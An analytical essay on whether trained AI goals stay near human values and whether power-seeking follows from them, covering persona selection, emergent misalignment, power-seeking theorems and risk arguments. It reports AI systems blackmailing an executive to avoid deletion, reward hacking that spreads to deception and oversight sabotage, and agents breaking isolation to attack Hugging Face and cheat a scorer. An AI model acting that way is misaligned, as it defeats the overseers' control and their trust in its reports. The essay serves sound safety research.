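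This is some of the best evidence that knowing about values is separate from acting on them. A model can learn a great deal about villains by reading about them, while training it to answer as a villain affects its behavior. But the artificial examples differed from the web documents in style as well as format. Vetter and colleagues think either the question-and-answer structure or the phrasing typical of a language model could explain the difference in effect.

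### The assistant as a character

Anthropic's persona selection model is a general explanation of results like these. According to Marks and colleagues, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the trained model behaves. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

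Bayes' rule shows how this could turn a narrow lesson into a broad change. Let $x_i$ be the requests in the training examples and $y_i$ the answers. Then the odds that the Assistant is malicious instead of helpful are

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{helpful} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{malicious})}{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{helpful})}$$

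Suppose that the odds of a programmer being malicious start at one in a million, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a helpful one to slip a security hole into an answer. After six examples, the odds are even, and after twelve they are a million to one in favor of malice. But if the user has asked for insecure code, a helpful programmer is as likely to provide it as a malicious one, so even 6,000 examples leave the odds unchanged. Researchers have found that adding such a request to the training examples, a technique known as inoculation prompting, prevents emergent misalignment. The same reasoning explains why insecure code did not cause emergent misalignment when Betley and colleagues presented it as educational.

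Fine-tuning can't literally follow this calculation. If 6,000 insecure examples each counted as evidence of malice, 120 secure ones could not outweigh them unless each was at least fifty times as informative. But gradient descent makes smaller and smaller changes once a model predicts its training examples well, so the later insecure examples probably had little effect. Marks and colleagues also think it is too strong to treat fine-tuning as only an update on evidence.

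They began a passage of private reasoning for Claude Opus 4 with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded this goal. Presumably, the model's training text included the paperclip maximizer, and the model supplied its goal as the sort of secret a fictional AI would have. The example shows that a model can draw on stories about AI when it produces an AI character, but not that Claude wanted to make paperclips.

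If the persona selection model is right, language models are likely to have the values of characters in human writing. That range is far narrower than the space of possible goals, but it includes the values of Iago and the Terminator, and a small amount of evidence can move a model from one part of that range to another.

### What models read about AI

If a model's Assistant comes partly from the text about machines in its training data, changing that text should change the Assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text.

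They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. The remaining two received ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which described AIs in high-stakes situations. In one set of documents the AIs behaved badly, and in the other they behaved well. Each model then answered questions that offered an "AI assistant" a choice between a safe action and a harmful but useful one, such as avoiding shutdown. The documents covered the situations in one group of questions, drawn from articles, but not those in another, drawn from textbooks. The models chose the harmful action at these rates:

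| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook questions are the better test, because a model could not do well on them by remembering a document about the same situation. The documents about good AIs still had a large effect, but those about bad AIs had none. A model choosing at random would take the harmful action half the time, so the scores of 45 and 51 per cent may reflect a lack of any firm tendency more than an inclination to do harm.

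Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which consisted of example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the harmful action on 9 per cent of the article questions, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about bad AIs also ended up safer than the one trained on ordinary text. This may be because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents clearly.

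The 1 per cent of the text that the developers chose therefore made a large difference, so human writing as a whole doesn't determine a single set of values for an AI. Documents about good AIs gave the models a better starting point, but the same group found that they did not prevent emergent misalignment. The models were also small, they were tested only on choosing between two written options, and their post-training did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that leading developers use for reasoning.

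### Whether preferences converge as models improve

The experiments described so far changed a model's training and looked for changes in its behavior. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead measured existing models' preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, then repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

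To turn these choices into a scale of values, they gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. How often a model should choose $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap between their average utilities, relative to their combined variance:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For example, if the utilities of two outcomes each have a variance of 1 and their averages differ by 1, $z$ is about 0.71 and the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 76 per cent of the time. If no set of utilities fits a model's choices, its preferences are incoherent.

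More capable models had more coherent preferences. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled groups of three options. In a separate test with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

The models' preferences also became more alike as their scores on a standard test of knowledge improved. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlap in the models' pretraining data causes this convergence. If so, the convergence is evidence against the independence reading for language models, because we could learn something about a model's values from its ability. It would not show that intelligence itself produces those values, since models trained on very different text might converge on different ones.

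The values that language models converged on included some that people don't profess. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by force, but also more opposed to future changes in their own values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its own well-being more than that of a middle-class American. The model might have denied these preferences if asked directly.

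These exchange rates are less solid than they sound. Mazeika and colleagues calculated them by fitting a curve to the utility of $N$ lives in each country:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

A fairly weak preference can produce a shocking exchange rate between lives in two countries. When $a$ is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is $e^{\Delta b / a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their values of $b$. With invented values of 0.2 for $a$ and 0.46 for $\Delta b$, the rate is about ten to one. But if the variances of the two utilities add up to 1 and the model chose between equal numbers of lives in the two countries, it would favour the preferred country only about 68 per cent of the time.

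Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options and combined the answers to correct for a tendency to favour whichever option comes first. With this method, a model that always answered "A" would look perfectly indifferent. Some of the apparent growth in firm preferences may therefore come from larger models' answers depending more on what the options say.

The models also only stated their choices, without having to act on them. A model could answer consistently because it has learned which outcomes people usually prefer, or which ones an AI assistant would be expected to choose, even if those answers had no influence on how it acts as an agent. Mazeika and colleagues could read the utilities from the models' internal activity, but a model predicting a character's preferences would also have to represent them internally. The open-ended questions are a step towards testing conduct,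 though a model gives up nothing by naming a painting.

The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that language models' stated preferences fall within a fairly narrow range, and weaker evidence about their goals. Retraining can change that range. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, and the effect carried over to new situations.

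### Whether reinforcement learning weakens the human starting point

All of these models were first trained on human text, but developers now use much more reinforcement learning than they once did. A program can learn to play chess or Go at a superhuman level from random weights and reward alone, without any human games to imitate. The first premise of the entanglement argument is false of such a program, so the argument does not apply to it. If reinforcement learning came to supply most of a language model's abilities, the argument would be much weaker for that model too.

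Short periods of reinforcement learning seem to move models between characters they have already learned. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving bad answers about health, law, cars or programming. It became misaligned on other subjects, and in its written reasoning it sometimes took on the role of a "bad boy" or of AntiGPT, a character users invented to get around safety rules. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training.

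The reward contained much less information than the written examples in the earlier experiments. A verdict of "good" or "bad" carries at most one bit. Selecting one of a thousand familiar characters takes about ten bits, so as few as ten verdicts could be enough in principle. A new set of values that took a million bits to describe would need at least a million verdicts. So it is unsurprising that brief training drew on an existing villain, but a long enough run could build something unlike any character in the pretraining text.

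Rewards can also shift a model's character unintentionally. Developers often reward a model for passing automatic tests, and it may learn to pass them without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on programming problems in this way became more likely to deceive people, make things up and sabotage oversight. But these models gave no misaligned answers in the main test, although their toxic persona feature was more active.

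In late 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a broader effect, which Vetter and colleagues cite as an example of emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning with a badly specified reward. Tice and colleagues cite the work as evidence that emergent misalignment can arise in realistic post-training. These results suggest that a model's human starting point is easy to shift, because developers may reward cheating by accident. But they don't show that models develop characters outside the human range, since a person who cheats is also more likely to lie about it.

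Marks and colleagues describe one way a model might start to leave that range. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch to whichever character kept a particular user talking. The whole system would then behave as if it had engagement as a goal, even if none of the characters wanted this. To predict its behaviour, we would have to understand both the characters and how the model chose between them.

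Some evidence suggests that post-training already does more than select a character. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which the user flipped a coin to choose between a task the model usually prefers and one it avoids. The model made the coin favour the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other task 1 per cent. Averaged over many such texts, the model before post-training showed little bias either way. The Assistant's preferences had somehow spread to text written in the user's voice. However, one comparison found that fewer than 1 per cent of a model's internal features were new after post-training.

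The evidence is similarly mixed on whether post-training gives models new abilities. Language models have trouble learning to reason in codes that were rare in their pretraining text, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out abilities that models already have. But small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appear to have acquired new ones.

Marks and colleagues have not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They present this as an impression, not a measurement, and they work for a company that builds these systems. None of the experiments here follows a model's values through a very long run of reinforcement learning, so they cannot show how long the human starting point lasts.

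They expect their account to be least reliable for tasks unlike anything a human character does, such as controlling hundreds of factories directly from industrial sensor data. An agent that learned to run a paperclip factory from random weights would have no human values to begin with. An agent trained from a language model would probably start with something like a factory manager's habits and concerns, but the rewards would preserve those concerns only where they helped produce paperclips, or at least did not get in the way.

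## Whether a narrow range of likely goals would be a safe one

An agent that kept some of a human manager's concerns while training rewarded it for paperclips would occupy a tiny part of the space of possible goals. This is reassuring only if the goals in that part are benign. Let $N$ be the set of goals that a training process $T$ produces with more than negligible probability, and $H$ the set of goals that would lead a powerful agent to do serious harm. Then

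$$P(g \in H \mid T) \;\approx \sum_{g \,\in\, N \cap H} P(g \mid T)$$

This formula does not include the size of $N$. If training could produce only ten goals, all equally likely, and nine of them gave an agent a reason to disable its off switch, the range would be narrow but very dangerous.

The usual reason for expecting something like this is instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His examples include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, and acquiring resources. An agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to make staples both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because neither could then pursue its goal.

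Even if almost every goal gives an agent a reason to seek power, it could still matter which goals training favours. The goals that developers aim for could be among the exceptions, just as cars with steering wheels are exceptions among possible cars.

A short time horizon can make a goal an exception. Suppose the factory agent makes 100 paperclips a day and could spend one day taking control of its wire supplier, after which it would make 110 a day. Over $n$ days it would gain $10(n-1)$ paperclips and lose 100, so the takeover yields more paperclips only if the agent cares about more than 11 days of production. An agent that cares about a single shift would leave the supplier alone, while one that cares about a year would gain 3,540 paperclips. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann accordingly limit their argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) to misaligned goals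 that are "broadly-scoped". They expect agents with such goals to become schemers, whose good behaviour would be rewarded, reinforcing the misaligned goals that motivated it.

### Power as a product of training

Ngo has also restated instrumental convergence as a claim about training. In his version, a wide range of possible training environments would lead a very capable agent to pursue goals such as self-preservation, resources and power. The agent might acquire some other final goal and work out that power would help achieve it. Or training might make it want power for its own sake, with no need to reason about why power is useful, because agents that wanted power did better.

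Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that kept collecting keys it no longer needed, a small example of a means becoming an end. Ngo predicts that training on hard enough tasks in rich enough environments would lead agents to pursue self-preservation, knowledge, resources and power as ends too.

He gives three limits on the argument. First, training environments differ from the real world, so they may reward different things. For example, an agent that could not improve itself during training would not come to want self-improvement for its own sake, although it might later work out that self-improvement was useful. Second, training proceeds by small changes and can only reinforce behaviour that the agent stumbles on. Tampering with the reward is hard to discover by accident, so training is unlikely to make an agent want to do it for its own sake. Third, if earlier AIs supply some of the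 feedback, it is difficult to say what a typical training environment is.

The limit on local search is less reassuring for today's agents than for one that started from random weights. A language model's training text describes people who tamper with records and cling to power, so the model may try such things early enough for training to reinforce them. But developers can penalize the attempts they notice. Ngo's version therefore depends on what the environment rewards and what developers can detect, both of which vary from one company to another.

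### Theorems about optimal agents

The best-known formal work on power-seeking began with *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alex Turner and colleagues. They studied agents that always choose the best action for a given reward function. The explainer *What are the power-seeking theorems?* describes the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the highest total reward an agent could obtain from there.

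A simple case shows why most reward functions favour power in this sense. Suppose that at the end of a shift an agent can accept shutdown, which is a single outcome, or stay on and bring about any one of nine others. If each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, the average value of the best of $k$ outcomes is

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

so the power of the shutdown state is 0.5 and the power of staying on is 0.9. Now take any list of ten different rewards and assign them to the ten outcomes in every possible order. In nine tenths of these assignments, the highest reward falls on an outcome that the agent can reach only by staying on.

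In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed the requirement that the agent be optimal. Their result covers any "parametrically retargetable" decision-maker, meaning one whose choices someone could redirect by changing a setting, such as its objective. If there are many more ways to redirect it towards staying on than towards shutting down, it stays on under most settings.

Chance events and actions the agent can undo are both common in real workplaces, but one critic has objected that the original theorems do not generally cover environments with either.

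Turner himself now warns against using the theorems to predict what trained agents will do. He mainly argues that reward only determines how strongly training reinforces an action, and is not what a trained agent tries to maximize. A theorem about the best policy for a reward function therefore doesn't describe the policy that training finds. He also sees no good evidence that language models will become dangerous unless someone directs them at a large-scale task. But he sets aside training that deliberately makes an AI agentic and autonomous, which leading developers now do.

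### From optimal agents to trained ones

Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to extend the theorems to agents that training would produce. They assume that the agent learns a goal, by which they mean internal representations of outcomes it favours and disfavours. The training-compatible goals are those that would all have led to the same well-rewarded behaviour during training. If $\pi(s)$ is the trained agent's action in situation $s$, the set is

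$$G_T = \{\, g : \pi(s) \text{ is a best action according to } g \text{ for every training situation } s \,\}$$

They then assume that the agent's goal is a uniform random draw from this set.

They illustrate the definition with the video game CoinRun. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end are both training-compatible goals. Wanting to fall into the nearest pit is not, because an agent with that goal would have behaved differently.

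Their main result concerns a choice about shutdown in a new situation. In a simplified version, the CoinRun agent enters a level with a switch that turns it off and three rooms that it can reach only by ignoring the switch. Neither the switch nor the rooms appeared in training. For any training-compatible goal that ranks the switch highest, swapping the values of the switch and one of the rooms gives a new goal. The new goal would have produced exactly the same behaviour in training, so it is also training-compatible, but an agent with this goal will avoid shutdown. Each original goal allows three such swaps, so a uniform draw gives the agent a 75 per cent chance of avoiding the switch. With a thousand rooms, the chance would be about 99.9 per cent.

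Drawing uniformly from the goals compatible with training improves on counting all possible goals, because it leaves out those that training would have eliminated. But it still relies on the principle of indifference, which treats each remaining goal as equally likely, and that assumption has already failed for trained agents. For example, wanting something yellow and wanting a line were both compatible with training in Langosco and colleagues' maze, but the agent strongly favoured yellow.

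The result still holds under a moderate bias. If there are $k$ rooms, and training favours each goal that accepts shutdown by a factor of $w$ over the goals made from it by an exchange, then the odds of avoiding shutdown are $k$ to $w$. With a thousand rooms, the agent would be likely to accept shutdown only if the bias were more than a thousand to one. But some of the biases measured in image classifiers were far larger, and nobody knows whether such biases would favour accepting shutdown or avoiding it.

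Developers can also change the set of training-compatible goals. If they include shutdowns in training and reward the agent for accepting them, exchanging the values would alter the agent's behaviour in training, so the proof would no longer apply to shutdowns of that kind. It would still apply to shutdowns that differed from the training examples in a way that mattered to the agent.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) states that Krakovna and Kramár's result still relies on an idealization, but one about training-compatibility instead of optimality. The paper nevertheless treats power-seeking as something that researchers have proved or measured in limited settings, such as small simulated worlds, and leaves open whether the most capable trained systems represent shutdown as a loss at all.

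### How much convergence the argument needs

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to work out which choices a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to make. He finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and keeping more choices open for later. He finds no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he did find support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

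In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad criticizes the leading theorems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong form of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a form that strong. In the CoinRun example, an agent that walks past an off switch to reach another room has avoided shutdown, but it has not tried to disempower anyone. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that the agent's goal favours gaining power over people, that the benefits outweigh the risks of trying, and that both hold in situations the agent will actually face.

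*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* accepts that power is a convergent goal but proves that no convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options. For instance, a company's agent might have to choose between a large stock of wire and a good relationship with the local government. Wire is more useful for some final goals and political influence for others, so we cannot predict the agent's choice just from knowing that it wants power. The choice is easier to predict when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any final goal.

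These criticisms weaken the inference that an agent with almost any goal will try to take over. They matter less if we already know roughly what an agent wants, because we can ask directly whether power would help it get that. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith gives an informal argument that needs no theorem. Power is useful for pursuing objectives, so agents that plan ahead in pursuit of problematic objectives will have incentives to seek it. He takes seriously the reply that it may not be very hard to train such agents not to seek power if developers try, and that human evolution involved no such effort.

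### Good character and independence

If language models tend to acquire human-like values, a developer might hope to make them safe by encouraging the most admirable ones. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested a version of this idea in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*. They used constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and rewrites answers according to written principles, and the same model or another then trains on the results.

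They compared three constitutions. The "Virtuous" constitution draws on Aristotle's ethics and tells the model to value truth, justice, self-respect and its own rational judgement. The "Subordinate" one adapts Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave, so the model leaves all ultimate ends to humans. The "Generic" one asks for helpful and harmless answers. After training versions of Mistral-7B, a small language model, on 2,000 examples each, the researchers asked whether various statements were something the model would say. There were about 60 statements in each of 13 categories, and another AI judged the answers. The models gave the answer that the researchers considered risky at these rates:

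| Subject of the statements | Virtuous | Subordinate | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring power | 28% | 10% | 22% |
| Independence from human oversight | 65% | 2% | 18% |
| Freedom from human monitoring | 68% | 12% | 47% |
| Refusing to defer to authorities | 52% | 7% | 25% |
| Becoming more creative | 72% | 23% | 85% |
| All 13 categories | 54% | 15% | 37% |

The Virtuous model stood out for expressing a wish for independence. It gave the risky answer to only four more of the 60 statements about acquiring power than the Generic model did, a difference that could easily be chance. The overall score also counts a wish to be more creative as a risk, which is hard to compare with a wish to escape oversight. Before any of this training, the model gave the risky answer 65 per cent of the time, so even training on the Virtuous constitution reduced the overall rate.

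Del Pinal and colleagues also tested larger models as office assistants. In 240 scenarios, the model learned of a decision affecting itself, such as a plan to replace it or require approval for its actions. Virtuous versions of Qwen3.5-35B acted against such decisions significantly more often than Subordinate ones. In a published example, a Virtuous model tried to prevent its own deletion by threatening to expose an executive's affair.

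Blackmail does not fit Aristotle's idea of virtue, and the constitution forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The model's instructions in that scenario were to put business results ahead of ethical constraints. The example is therefore better evidence that training on virtuous principles may not produce a virtuous agent than that virtue leads to blackmail.

But the obedient Subordinate models were more willing to help with dangerous or illegal requests, and more likely to carry out harmful orders from an employer. A narrow range of goals can be safe in one respect and dangerous in another. An agent that never resists control is easier to correct when it is wrong, but it is also more useful to a person with bad aims.

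### Objectives that are nearly right

Some of the danger may come from an agent that is very good at pursuing an objective close to the intended one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. In their example, an AI runs the software for an electricity grid and tries to minimize the number of outages. Most outages happen because safety systems cut the power when a sensor reading is too high. The AI loosens the limits on these readings, then alters the simulator so that its software still passes the safety tests. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

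Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the values of two reference outcomes. The first comes from a robot with random weights, which falls over and lies there, useless but doing little damage. The second comes from a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective and might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much an objective must reflect what the designer really wants if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold. With some notation simplified, it is

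$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\max}}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $r^*$ is the designer's real preferences, $\hat r$ is the objective given to the agent, and $I$ is the number of bits of information that $\hat r$ carries about $r^*$. $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, and $\varepsilon$ is slightly above the value of maximizing an arbitrary objective. $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two coins are if they land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$. $p_{\max}$ is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most easily attained outcome if it tried.

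With invented values of 0.5 for $V^\dagger$ and 0.001 for $\varepsilon$, the last term is about 4 bits. If even the most attainable outcome had a one-in-a-million chance, the objective would need at least 4 million bits of information about the designer's preferences, which is only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for their coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would need to list millions or billions of outcomes in case some proved unattainable.

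The size of the bound therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are and on how much the agent can infer about one outcome from another. The theorem assumes that it can infer nothing, but human preferences allow some inference, since a person who objects to a blackout in one city will probably object to one in the next. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The agent in the model also knows its environment and maximizes the objective exactly, so Turner's warning applies to it as well. The theorem describes a danger for agents close to this ideal, but does not show that training produces them.

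In the same model, under a mild condition, designers do not need a perfect objective if they limit the agent's capability by the right amount. Some objective containing very little information is then enough to make the agent more useful than doing nothing. Developers already apply a limit of this sort when they penalize a language model for straying too far from its pretrained behaviour. However, the limited agent will also miss some unusual strategies that would have been valuable.

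### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

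According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. They did not find that the agents were trying to gain power in general. Greenblatt's summary (2026) describes days of coordinated effort to get the scorer to accept cheats. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

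This motive, getting a scorer to accept an answer, is far from a random point in the space of goals. It is close to what training rewards, and the two lead to the same behaviour when an honest answer is easy enough. Here the agents treated another company's systems as a means of getting an answer accepted. The incident supports a modest form of instrumental convergence, in which even a narrow goal can give a capable agent a reason to cross boundaries when that would help.

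The attack should not count as 700 separate observations, because the agents came from the same developer and influenced one another through the board. The investigators also had to infer motives from what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. The best explanation of the attack on this evidence is that the agents wanted to beat the scorer, but the evidence cannot show whether any of them wanted a high score for its own sake.

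### The weakest premise that a risk argument needs

An argument for serious risk does not require training to produce arbitrary goals. It can start from the much weaker claim that a training process developers will use has a more than negligible chance of producing a dangerous agent. Such an agent would be highly capable, would meet situations where it could advance its goal by doing serious harm, and would have no other motive strong enough to stop it.

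This premise does not imply that most possible goals are dangerous, that an agent's goal is drawn at random from any set, or that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. The agent's goal could be very close to the intended one, as with the electricity grid, or a familiar one, such as pleasing an employer. It could even be obedience, if the person giving the orders wanted something terrible. The agent does not have to be a schemer or want power for its own sake.

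The premise is still a substantial claim, and Thorstad's objection applies to it. Breaking into a company is a real harm, but a vastly smaller one than human extinction, and the Hugging Face incident does not show that any agent would pursue its goal that far. Anyone who argues that such agents could cause extinction has to give reasons to expect extreme actions from the goals that training favours, and to doubt that developers would notice and correct them in time.

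The premise does not depend on the orthogonality thesis. The thesis would be false if every highly intelligent agent had to have a recognizably human goal and none could want paperclips or anything else that humans find pointless. The premise could still be true in that case, because recognizably human goals include conquest, revenge and winning at any cost. The thesis could also be true and the premise false, if every training process in use reliably produced kind and cautious agents.

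So the orthogonality thesis is neither necessary nor sufficient for the premise. It bears on the premise only by ruling out the view that every sufficiently intelligent agent must be good. If that view were true, no training process could produce a highly intelligent agent with a harmful goal, and the premise would be false for agents at that level. A risk argument therefore has to reject the view, but it needs only some harmful goals to be compatible with high intelligence, whereas Bostrom claimed that almost all goals are. History already shows that harmful goals are compatible with human-level intelligence.
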